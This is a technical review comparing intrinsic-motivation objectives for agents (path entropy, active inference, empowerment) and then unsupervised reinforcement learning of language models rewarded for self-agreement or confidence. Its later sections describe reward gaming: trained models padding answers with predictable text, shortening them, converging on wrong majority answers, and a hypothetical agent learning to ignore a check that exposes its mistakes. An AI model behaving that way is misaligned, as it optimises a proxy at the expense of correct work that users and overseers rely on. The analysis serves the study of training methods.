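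The corner result also limits what the representations can contain. In a counterexample from the paper, the agent reaches states H and K in identical ways. In each state, one action leads to J, another leads to L, and a third leads randomly to one or the other. The random action leads to J 20% of the time from H and 50% of the time from K. Since it is a mixture of the other two, no optimal skill uses it, and both representations treat H and K as the same state. The paper proves this can't happen if the variables that matter for control change deterministically and any two of their values are reachable from a common start in the same number of steps. Under these conditions, the backward representation distinguishes every controllable situation, so it retains enough to solve any task that depends only on those variables.

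## Maximising path entropy and minimising expected free energy

A skill-learning agent gets variety from having many policies, each of which may be quite predictable, but a single policy can also produce variety if the agent is rewarded for acting unpredictably at every step. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes such an objective, the maximum occupancy principle, for artificial agents and as a theory of animal behaviour. Under this principle, the goal of behaviour is to follow as wide a variety of future paths as possible, where a path is a sequence of actions and the states they lead to. Food and safety are only means to that end, because an agent that dies has no more paths to follow.

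The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ is

−α log π(a | s) − β log P(s′ | s, a)

The first term is large when the agent takes an action it rarely takes in that state, and the second is large when the next state is an unlikely result of that action. On average, they equal the entropy of the agent's action and the entropy of the next state given the action. α and β weight the two terms, and most of the experiments use α = 1 and β = 0, so only action entropy counts. The discounted sum of these rewards is the path entropy.

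Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the logarithm from a few requirements on how a path is scored: rarer paths must score higher, the score must vary smoothly with probability, and the score of a two-step path must be the sum of the scores of its steps. If an agent takes a step with probability 1/2 and then one with probability 1/4, the whole path has probability 1/8, so the score for 1/8 must equal the scores for 1/2 and 1/4 added together. Only a logarithm meets these requirements for all probabilities.

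### A Bellman equation with a random optimum

Because the scores add up, the value of a state is the entropy of the next step plus γ times the average value of the state that follows. The reward depends on the policy, which could have ruined the theory for extrinsic rewards. But if the values of the next states are known, the best action probabilities in the current state have an exact formula:

π(a | s) ∝ exp((β × entropy of the next state + γ × average value of the next state) / α)

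This is a softmax policy, which makes better actions more probable without ever ruling out the others. Putting it back into the recursion removes the policy altogether:

V(s) = α log Σ over actions of exp((β × entropy of the next state + γ × average value of the next state) / α)

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution, that no policy achieves higher values, and that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the solution from any starting guess. They first set every value to zero. Entropy is never negative, so each round can only raise the values, and the values can't grow without limit because the number of actions and states is finite. They then use a squeeze argument to show that every other starting guess leads to the same limit. The effect of the starting guess shrinks by a factor of γ per round, as it does for an ordinary reward.

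In the three-state world with action entropy only and γ = 0.9, A is the one state where the agent has a choice. B and C each have 0.9 times the value of A, so V(A) = ln 2 + 0.81 × V(A). This gives V(A) = ln 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 3.65 nats, and the agent chooses B and C with equal probability.

Unlike state entropy, path entropy depends on the order of the agent's visits. Tossing a coin on every trip to choose between the two places adds 1 bit each time, alternating adds nothing, and picking one place at random and staying with it adds 1 bit on the first trip only. Tossing a coin on every trip is therefore the only optimal policy.

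The algorithm needs the transition probabilities. When β is zero, an agent that doesn't know them can use existing maximum-entropy reinforcement learning methods. These methods normally add action entropy to a task reward, but here the task reward is set to zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did this with neural networks for a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to walk, jump and spin. They acknowledge that the theory of learning under their principle is still incomplete.

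### Why mutual information does not add up

The mutual information between a path of actions and the resulting path of states has no such recursion. Suppose wind carries an agent into one of two rooms at random. In the first room, the agent tosses a coin to choose between two doors, and in the second it takes the only door. Each door leads to a different place.

Step by step, the actions and states share half a bit. The wind ignores the agent, so the first step contributes nothing. The second contributes 1 bit in the first room and none in the second. But over the whole path they share 1.5 bits, because the agent's choice of door also reveals which room the wind put it in. The extra bit reflects the agent's reaction to the wind, and no single step contains it. (The numbers are from a counterexample by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, with rooms and doors added.)

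Path entropy passes the same test. The wind contributes 1 bit and the doors contribute half a bit on average, for a total of 1.5 bits. This equals the entropy of the three possible paths, which have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* cites additivity as a reason to regard entropy as more fundamental than mutual information. But Leibfried and colleagues give a Bellman equation for per-step mutual information, so the argument applies only to objectives that measure information over a whole path.

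### An agent that risks death for variety

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues claim that their principle gives an agent a "survival instinct". A dead agent has only one action, which is to stay dead, so its path entropy is zero from then on. This is the lowest value a state can have, because entropy can't be negative.

The three-state world can test this claim. Let C be a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave, with a value of 0. The equation for A becomes

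V(A) = ln(exp(0.81 × V(A)) + 1)

The solution is about 1.43 nats, down from 3.65, and the optimal policy enters C with probability 0.24 on every visit to A. Only about 7% of agents survive ten such decisions, whereas an agent rewarded for staying alive would never enter C.

Over ten decisions, there are eleven possible paths, since the agent can enter C at any of the ten decisions or not at all. Without discounting, path entropy is highest when all eleven are equally likely, and the agent dies in ten of them. Always choosing B is safe, but it leaves the agent with one predictable path, so its path entropy is zero, the same as if it were dead.

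More generally, a softmax policy gives every available action a positive probability. If an action that leads to certain death stays available, and the probability of choosing it doesn't shrink, an agent that maximises path entropy will eventually choose it.

A small change to the objective weakens the preference for life further. Researchers often replace action entropy with the negative KL divergence from the agent's policy to a default policy. If the default is to choose every available action equally often, the best possible score is zero in every state, including death. The optimal agent then acts at random everywhere and enters C half the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that such an agent died very quickly in their simulations.

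### What larger worlds change

In that example, the agent could only choose between living and dying. If A leads to two safe places as well as to C, the agent can vary its path without risking its life, and the probability of entering C falls from 0.24 to 0.023. With eight safe places, it is about 1 in 57,000. More foresight also lowers the probability, though less sharply. With one safe place, it falls to about 0.06 when γ is raised to 0.99, and to about 0.01 when γ is raised to 0.999.

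The worlds that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated are much more like the later cases. In one, an agent with up to nine moves to choose from at each step roams four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. It loses a unit of energy per step and dies at zero, so it usually starves only after a long run of bad choices. The agent visited every part of the arena unless the food was poor. When its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no variation, although nothing rewarded it for eating. It ate more often when it could store less energy.

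In another world, a "cat" chased a "mouse" that maximised path entropy. The mouse learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then run to the food. It circled in both directions about equally often, while an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. The survival agent had to take random actions on 6% of steps for its average lifespan to match the mouse's, which suggests that it would otherwise have lived longer. Maximising path entropy therefore tends to keep an agent alive in a rich world, but not for as long as possible.

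The weight β creates a separate risk because it rewards randomness that the agent doesn't control. If C isn't terminal but shows a fair coin toss, an agent with α = β = 1 goes there on two trips out of three. With β = 0, it ignores the coin. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so agents there moved at random whatever they tried to do. Raising β drew the agent into the room, and raising γ drew it out because it couldn't reliably reach food there.

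The same term explains what they call a basic form of altruism. In this experiment the agent can open a fence that confines a randomly moving pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time at β = 0 and almost always at β = 1. This gave the pet more freedom, but under this objective its movement is just another source of random states, like the coin.

Even with β = 0, the result depends on what the designer counts as an action. If C has ten buttons that all send the agent back to A, the agent goes to C on 89% of trips. The review calls the extreme case the "grand roulette", in which a gambler stays at a wheel forever because it offers so many bets.

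### Expected free energy

Active inference leads to almost the opposite objective. Karl Friston and others developed active inference from the free energy principle, according to which living things persist by keeping their observations unsurprising, for instance by keeping their body temperature within a safe range. An agent usually can't calculate surprise exactly, so it minimises an upper bound on it called the variational free energy.

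When it plans, the agent minimises expected free energy, which is the free energy it predicts for the future under each possible plan. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives it as the sum of two terms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the KL divergence from the observations the agent predicts to the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is the agent's average uncertainty about what it will observe even when it knows the true state, so ambiguity is high in fog and low in good light. Expected free energy can also be written as the negative sum of the agent's expected preference for what it will see and its expected information gain. The preferences are a probability distribution, so preferring an observation means assigning it a high probability in advance.

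Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues study a version in which the agent sees the true state, so there is no ambiguity and only the risk remains. Suppose the preferences in the original three-state world are 0.5 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.24 for C. Transitions are certain, so the risk of a move is −log₂ of the preference for its destination. The risk is 1.94 bits for B and 2.06 bits for C. The best policy is always to choose B, even though the agent only slightly prefers it to C.

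The proof that the optimum is deterministic works backwards from the final step. There, the expected free energy of a policy is the average of the values for the individual actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. This average is lowest when the policy always takes the action with the lowest value. That fixes the minimum expected free energy for each state at the final step, so the same argument applies one step earlier, and so on back to the start. An optimal policy can choose randomly only between actions that tie for the lowest value. The result also follows from treating the problem as an ordinary MDP, since each action's contribution to the expected free energy is a fixed function of state and action, and the reward is the negative of that function.

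This depends on calculating the divergence separately for each sequence of actions and then averaging. If the agent instead averaged its predictions over its own random choices before comparing them with its preferences, it would do best to match those preferences by going to B on 52% of trips.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that minimising discounted expected free energy is the same as maximising survival if transitions are deterministic, all living states are equally preferred and death is strongly dispreferred. In the four-room environment, they gave the free-energy agent a very slight preference for food, and it settled on a single food source. They also gave their reward-seeking agent a tiny bonus for food. Without these incentives, each agent would have had many equally good policies, so the contrast with the path-entropy agent's wandering is partly due to how the experimenters broke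 the ties.

Uncertain transitions can make an agent that is supposed to avoid surprise choose a noisy TV. If C has the coin again and the agent prefers B, heads and tails equally, it goes to C on every trip. Going to C has an expected free energy 1 bit lower than going to B, because the coin spreads the agent's predictions over two of the states it prefers instead of one.

### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay in it. In the review's version, the room has water, food and shelter, so a person inside stays as close as possible to their preferred bodily states and has no reason to leave.

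Active-inference theorists can reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Kiefer describes the agent's preferences as homeostatic set points, and any departure from them has a high free energy. An animal whose model predicts daylight, movement and company would therefore find a dark room very surprising. Kiefer also stresses that expected free energy includes a drive for information whatever the preferences are, which would lead the agent to explore unfamiliar places.

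The reply about preferences blocks the conclusion that every agent must seek the dark, but it makes the theory's predictions depend on a distribution that somebody has to supply. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, following earlier work on active inference, convert a reward R into preferences proportional to exp(λR), where λ sets their strength. In a deterministic, fully observed world this works for any ordinary reward, so with suitable preferences the theory can explain both an agent that leaves the room and one that stays. The drive for information is a more specific answer, but it fades as the agent learns its world, so it can't keep an agent out of the dark room for good unless the world outside keeps changing.

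### Two uncertain food sources

Kiefer objects that the agents in the experiments by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could observe the full state, so the ambiguity term had no effect. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the theories in a world where the agent has to infer part of the state. This is not an independent test, because Rubén Moreno-Bote also co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed the maximum occupancy principle.

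The world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. It can store 30 units of energy, loses one per step, gains 15 from a full source, and dies at zero. At each step a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it, so it keeps a belief about each source and updates it by Bayes' rule.

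They tested three agents:

- The path-entropy agent, with β = 0, moved between the two sources throughout its life. Its actions were varied when it had more than about 15 units of energy and became much more predictable below that.
- The active-inference agent preferred all living states equally and gave death a very low preference. In its deterministic form, it settled at one source, stayed close to it and lived a long time.
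- The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead. It also reached one source and explored only nearby, but the other source was eight steps away, beyond its horizon. Looking ten steps ahead would have meant considering almost ten million action sequences instead of 3,125.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also added randomness to the active-inference agent's choices, controlled by an inverse temperature d (a higher d means less randomness). At d = 0.8, the agent lived about as long as the path-entropy agent, and its actions were about as varied.

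| | Path entropy | Active inference, d = 0.8 | Active inference, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 | almost none |
| Time spent standing on a source | 26% | 41% | 99.8% |
| Episodes that reached both sources | 94% | 80–85% | almost none |

The active inference agent survived steadily longer as d increased, from an average of 539 steps at d = 0.5 to 4,883 at d = 10, but it covered less of the grid. No value of d let it both survive as long as the path-entropy agent and cover as much of the grid. But the path-entropy agent's lifespan was near the low end of these values, so a designer who mainly wanted the agent to survive would choose active inference with a high d.

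The comparison with a random active-inference agent is also slightly awkward. The path-entropy agent's randomness is part of its optimum, but the active-inference agent's randomness comes from outside, so at any finite d that agent isn't minimising its own objective.

The set-up explains much of why the active-inference agent keeps to the food sources. Observations are clear only at the sources, so the ambiguity term acts as a fixed bonus of 0.69 nats for every step the agent spends on one. With flat preferences, an unpredictable energy level also lowers the risk term, as the coin did. The agent can't be sure whether the source will be full at the next step, and this uncertainty adds as much as 0.5 nats more. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active-inference agent to explore more widely in a world where the uncertainty is more spread out.

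Their results also depend on the cost they assign to death. The agent's stated preference for being dead is one in a million per step, which with γ = 0.99 implies a total cost of −ln(10⁻⁶)/(1 − 0.99), or about 1,382. They used 100 instead, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37 per step. With a cost of 0, the agent preferred to starve unless d was above about 2.5. With 1,382, it lived far longer but explored much less, and below 10 to 15 units of energy its behaviour was almost deterministic at every d. They chose 100 because the agent then both survived and explored. That choice seems generous to active inference, but it means the agent in the main comparison doesn't have the preferences stated for it.

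The paper also reports similar behaviour in a second version of the world, where the agent's visits can change how fast a source empties. But with the listed parameter values, a source has a 20% chance of emptying whether or not the agent is there, so the two versions are the same and the similar behaviour adds no evidence.

### Whether the objectives are one principle

Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are all ways to maximise entropy under a constraint. Because empowerment is a mutual information, maximising it means keeping actions varied on condition that they have recognisable effects. An active-inference agent keeps its options open on condition that its observations stay close to the ones it prefers. (Kiefer works at VERSES, a company that builds on active inference, and thanks Friston for conversations about the paper, so this side of the debate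 isn't neutral either.)

On this view, the proof of determinism applies only to a reduced version of active inference. In the full version, the agent infers its own plan by minimising the average expected free energy of its plans minus the entropy of its distribution over them. The best distribution gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−expected free energy). With preferences of 0.26 for B and 0.24 for C, the agent goes to B on 52% of trips rather than every trip. Both sides' conclusions are correct because they concern different objectives.

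The objectives do coincide in one special case. If the world is deterministic and every plan has the same expected free energy, the full version makes all plans equally likely. Maximising path entropy over a fixed number of steps without discounting does the same, provided that both methods count the same plans. This condition matters when the agent can die. If a plan ends at death, there are eleven plans over ten decisions at A, and the agent enters C at the first decision with probability 1/11. If plans also include the moves a dead agent would attempt, half of them begin with C.

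Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy has a hidden constraint. In the simulations, death is a state of zero entropy, but a real body decays into a more disordered state. An agent that maximises entropy should therefore find death attractive, unless the theory first separates the agent from its surroundings and counts only what the agent can do.

This objection doesn't affect the version with β = 0, which counts only the agent's own actions and is used in most of the published experiments, but it is a serious problem for the general theory. Suppose C is terminal, β is 1, and the dead agent's body changes at random among sixteen configurations that count as states. Death then yields ln 16 nats of entropy per step forever, and the agent enters C 99% of the time.

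The table compares different objectives in the three-state world with a terminal C. The discount is 0.9, except where the table gives another value.

| Objective | Chance of entering C at each visit to A |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy, reduced version, death strongly dispreferred | 0% |
| One-step potential empowerment, summed over time | 0% |
| Path entropy, β = 0, γ = 0.99 | 6% |
| Path entropy, β = 0 | 24% |
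| Action entropy relative to a uniform default policy | 50% |
| Path entropy, β = 1, with a randomly changing dead body | 99% |

Entropy appears in the formulas for all these objectives, so an observer who knows only that an agent maximises entropy under some constraint can infer almost nothing about whether it will survive. Its survival depends on the constraint, the discount and what counts as a state or an action.

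Kiefer also suggests that all agents maximise occupancy on the longest timescale, because the entropy of the universe can only increase. But this would hold whether the agent went to B or to C, so it can't help predict which one the agent will choose.

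## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

An agent that maximises path entropy earns reward for acting unpredictably. Researchers have trained language models with nearly the opposite reward, which is highest when a model is sure of its answer or gives the same answer every time. The usual way to improve a model's mathematical reasoning is to reward correct final answers, so somebody has to supply the correct answer to every training problem. Researchers use rewards for confidence or consistency because these can be computed without the correct answers.

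The most common version uses a majority vote. The model writes several solutions to a problem, choosing each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. A program then compares the final answers, and a learning algorithm makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The reward differs from that of an answer checker in one respect:

answer checker: 1 if the answer is the correct one, otherwise 0

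majority vote: 1 if the answer is the most frequent one in the group, otherwise 0

Other versions reward the model's confidence in its solution, measured by the probability it assigns to the solution or by low entropy in its next-token distributions.

The checker's reward is extrinsic, because it is a fixed function of the problem and the answer. The majority reward is intrinsic in the sense that it depends on the policy. An answer of 12 gets a reward of 1 while most of the policy's solutions end in 12, but 0 once most end in 15. Designers want correctness, though, and use agreement only as a substitute for it, sometimes a bad one. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which the correct answer, 13, gets no reward because most solutions arrived at 4.

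With many samples, the expected reward on a problem is the probability of the model's most common answer. Any policy that always gives the same answer therefore earns the maximum reward of 1, even if that answer is wrong. Unlike state entropy, which is concave in the occupancy, the expected reward is convex in the answer probabilities, so its maxima lie at the corners, where one answer has probability 1. Each possible answer has its own maximum, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

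### Convergence on the initial majority answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a version of this for a single problem. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without correct answers.) In each round, they hold the current majority answer fixed and look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence of the new policy from the current one

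where β sets the cost of change. The best policy multiplies the probability of each solution by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer has probability p, this gives

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1 and the model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Round | Majority answer | Second answer | Third answer |
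|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If the second answer is correct, every round makes the model worse. If the model were rewarded by an answer checker instead, the same formula would raise the second answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.54, 0.76 and then 0.90 over three rounds.

In practice, each round is a single gradient step that covers only part of this distance. The theorem states that p still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and training keeps making progress. The main text requires only that p rise in every round, which is too weak, since p could go from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on without ever passing 0.7. The proof in the appendix instead assumes that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance, which is enough for p to converge to 1.

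The convergence is geometric, meaning that each later round multiplies the remaining gap, 1 − p, by nearly the same factor. With full updates, that factor approaches e^(−1/β). In the example, the first three factors are 0.54, 0.44 and 0.40, and the limit is 0.37. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the full update, the factor approaches 0.94.

Only the answer becomes deterministic. The model can still reach it in many ways, because a full update multiplies the probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by the same factor. The result depends on measuring the divergence from the latest policy. If the designer measured it from the initial model instead, the best p in the example would stay at 0.73 as long as the majority answer stayed the same.

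The assumption of a stable majority needs many samples. With eight samples and ties broken at random, the leading answer in the example wins only 68% of the votes, and the second answer wins 23%. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for problems on which the correct answer leads by a margin Δ:

probability of a wrong vote ≤ (K − 1) × exp(−GΔ²/2)

K is the number of possible answers and G is the number of samples. If the leading answer in the example is correct, the bound is 0.04 for 200 samples but useless for eight, where it exceeds 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling noise, which shrinks with more samples, from the bias that remains with any number of samples when the model's true majority answer is wrong.

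He and colleagues checked the theorem on four problems, with 1,024 samples per step. Within 50 steps, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% on all four, and the majority answer never changed.

### Extending the theorem to confidence and entropy

To cover other rewards, He and colleagues write each one as an increasing function of a cross-entropy or its negative. The cross-entropy, −Σ q log π, is the average surprise under the model's distribution π when outcomes come from a reference distribution q. The rewards differ mainly in their choice of q.

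| Reward | Reference q | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole solution | certainty in each token the model chose | minus |
| Average log-probability per token | certainty in each token the model chose | minus |
| Low average token entropy | the model's own distribution | minus |
| Majority vote | certainty in the answer the model gave | minus |
| Self-certainty | equal probability for every token | plus |

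They argue that under any reward with a minus sign, a more probable solution gets a higher reward. The next update then multiplies the ratio of its probability to a less probable solution's by exp(difference in reward/β), so the ratio keeps growing. They call this a proof sketch and exclude self-certainty, because a more probable solution doesn't always get a higher reward under it.

The premise holds for the probability of the whole solution. Under the majority vote, it holds only between the majority answer and any other, since all other answers earn 0 however probable they are. That is enough for the majority answer's lead to keep growing. The premise doesn't hold for the averages. Suppose a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.01 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.001. Their average log-probabilities per token are −0.46 and −0.07, so the longer solution earns more although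 it is ten times less likely. A model trained on this reward may become very predictable without settling on the answer it initially preferred.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions per problem. They tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with the majority reward matched or beat training with correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions, and nearly every setting ended in decline. The most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

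The type of reward affected how training failed. Performance declined most slowly under majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short answers, since each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. The two averaged rewards led the model to pad its solutions with repetitive text, whose tokens are easy to predict.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They conclude that these rewards help when a model's confidence already tends to match correctness.

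They propose measuring this match by the "Model Collapse Step", the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is how often the majority reward agrees with the checker's. Seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from later training with correct answers. Training all seven with correct answers used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test. Reward accuracy, as defined, can't be calculated without correct answers, although He and colleagues say the test needs none. The test therefore saves only computation, and seven models are too few to show how reliable the indicator is.

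### Rewarding short answers

*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) separates confidence from length, which the entropy rewards in earlier work had often mixed. For example, a 100-token solution with an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token has a higher average than a 1,000-token solution at 0.1 nats per token, but a lower total (50 nats compared with 100).

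They compared five rewards. Two were the negatives of total and average entropy, and a third was a penalty for length. The other two use each token's collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the model's distribution would match. One adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithms are never positive, so extra tokens usually lower the reward. The other adds up the probabilities themselves, so extra tokens always raise the reward. The table gives overall accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

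| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.7 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 24.9 |
| Correct answers | 51.0 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 26.4 |
| Low total entropy | 52.2 | 60.7 | 44.4 | collapse |
| Low average entropy | 51.2 | 55.7 | 44.0 | collapse |
| Short length | 52.7 | 63.1 | 44.7 | collapse |
| Log collision probability | 52.1 | 59.9 | 44.5 | collapse |
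| Collision probability | collapse | collapse | collapse | collapse |

The length penalty did best among the rewards that don't use correct answers, although it ignores both the model's answer and its confidence. This may be largely because responses were limited to about 4,000 tokens. A model that runs out of tokens before answering can improve by writing less, even if it reasons no better. Zhang and colleagues suspect this, and when they doubled the limit for Qwen3-8B, the log collision reward did better than the length penalty.

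The results also suggest that initial accuracy alone does not decide the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, collapsed immediately under every reward that did not use correct answers. But Qwen3-8B gained up to 22 points from a starting accuracy of 41.0%, while the DeepSeek model started at 43.9% and gained less than one point. All the runs that improved later collapsed, so Zhang and colleagues stopped each one at its highest validation accuracy, which requires some problems with known answers.

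They call their explanation of stability "manifold envelopment". They first grouped tokens by how their entropy changed during training, which gave a low-entropy group of digits and symbols, a medium group of words such as "Let" and "So", and a high group of words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". They then plotted the average entropies of the three groups as a point in three dimensions, and measured the volume of the region these points covered during training. Successful runs stayed within a compact region. Qwen3-8B covered a volume of only 0.006 when it collapsed under the collision-probability reward, and Llama-3.1-8B covered 8.125 when it collapsed under total entropy.

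This describes two kinds of failure, one with too little variation and one with too much, but it doesn't yet predict either. Zhang and colleagues cut off each path at its highest accuracy or at its collapse, so they had to know the outcome before they could measure the volume. They acknowledge that the manifold is a geometric metaphor without a formal definition.

### Why one problem's votes affect another's answers

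Taken alone, the sharpening theorem predicts the early gains but not the later collapse. Suppose the correct answer starts with probability 0.5 on 60 of 100 problems, where it is the majority answer, and 0.3 on the other 40, where it is not. If every problem settled on its initial majority answer, accuracy would rise from 42% to 60% and stay there. Accuracy can fall close to zero only if the majority answer changes from correct to wrong on many problems, which the theorem's first assumption rules out.

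Training can also do better than the theorem allows. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which majority-vote training raised a model's majority accuracy, measured with 64 samples, from 66.4% to 85.2%. That figure could not have risen if training only moved the model towards its initial majority answer on each problem. In the paper's own runs, the majority answer on problems outside the training set changed from wrong to correct about three times as often as it would from repeated sampling alone.

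Their explanation is that all problems share the model's parameters. In a typical batch, a problem's own votes account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from other problems. Wrong votes push the parameters in largely unrelated directions, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the useful part of the update grows in proportion to the batch size. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76, yet the combined update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those.

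Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of an answer checker's rewards. When they reversed each reward independently with probability ε, the expected update shrank to 1 − 2ε of its original size but kept its direction, so reversing 30% at random left 40% of the useful update. Reversing the same fraction by a shared rule, which selected the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones, made the update lose its original direction. This is strong evidence against treating each problem separately, but it covers only single updates. Over a whole run, training with correct answers still produced higher majority accuracy on new problems.

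The experiments of He and colleagues also fit this account. They trained the model on 32 problems chosen so that almost every initial majority answer was wrong. The majority answers on those problems stayed wrong, but the model's accuracy on two competition sets improved.

Shared parameters can also cause the collapse. He and colleagues found that training on up to 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more always collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Peize Ding, 2026) explains this with a model in which each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + are u + λv, where u is specific to each problem, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the coupling. With N problems, each u receives 1/N of the training signal, but v receives the signal from all of them.

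If the model is still undecided on most problems, a small shift in v towards + changes some votes, and the changed votes push v further. Meanwhile each problem is becoming surer of its own answer, which eventually stops this feedback. More problems slow this second process without slowing the first, so collapse begins at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(F*/F))

F is the initial speed at which a problem sharpens. When each vote has three samples and the favoured answer has probability p, F is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). F* is the maximum of F, reached at p = 0.79. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.62, the formula gives about 506 problems, and simulations gave 536. Above that number, the model collapses to giving the same answer to every problem and earns almost the full reward. In simulations where p started above 0.79, the model never collapsed.

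Peize Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version built without a shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back restored the collapse. But a simulation based on each network's initial state was right only 71% of the time about whether most runs would collapse. A bonus for balancing the two answers stopped the network from always giving the same answer, though its accuracy still fell to chance.

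This account is compatible with that of Wilson and colleagues, because a shared error too small to affect one update can grow over hundreds of them.

Another way to prevent collapse is to change which tokens the model learns from. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell as models began to give the same final answer to different problems. Ye and colleagues kept a reward based on agreement but excluded the final-answer tokens from the update, so the model could increase its reward only by changing the reasoning before the answer. Training then remained stable on all three models they tested. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% at the peak of majority-vote training and 43.9% when trained with correct answers. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with the share of solutions that gave the same answer, so excluding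 the answer tokens may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, the result suggests that rewarding agreement does not inevitably cause collapse.

Models' outputs can also become less varied when an answer checker supplies the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which success on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

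### One answer, or many steps with tools

The sharpening theorem can predict a final policy because its setting is simple. A solution has many tokens, but nothing outside the model intervenes between them, so the whole solution counts as one action. The model has no environment to explore, and researchers can estimate its starting distribution by sampling answers before training. An idealised policy can also assign any probabilities to the possible solutions, so multiplying and rescaling those probabilities always produces an achievable policy.

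These conditions can fail when a model acts over many steps, for instance by running code, searching the web or editing files. Suppose a model runs a check that exposes its mistake 40% of the time. It gives the right answer in those runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, so the majority reward goes to the wrong answer. Under the formula, runs in which the check misses the mistake would become more common, but the model cannot control how often the check misses it. But it can learn to ignore the check, which would raise agreement from 60% to 100%.

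Some of the theory still applies within a single round, because the majority answer is fixed and the reward is therefore an ordinary one that arrives at the end of the run. If the run can be modelled as a finite MDP and there is no KL penalty, some deterministic policy is optimal. If the tools always respond the same way to the same actions, the multiply-and-rescale formula also holds.

The outcome of repeated rounds is much harder to predict. A small change in the policy may lead the model to a web page or file that it almost never reached before, and what it finds there may change the majority answer. This would have been hard to foresee from the initial samples. The model's initial knowledge also no longer limits what it can learn, because a search can turn up an answer that the model would never have produced alone.

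The training runs in these studies used problems with a definite final answer, so they don't test the many longer tasks that have no such answer to vote on. As He and colleagues point out, voting needs a rule for deciding when two answers agree. Two runs might repair a program in different ways and both be right. Running the program's tests would identify both as successes, but the reward would then come from the tests rather than from the model's agreement with itself.
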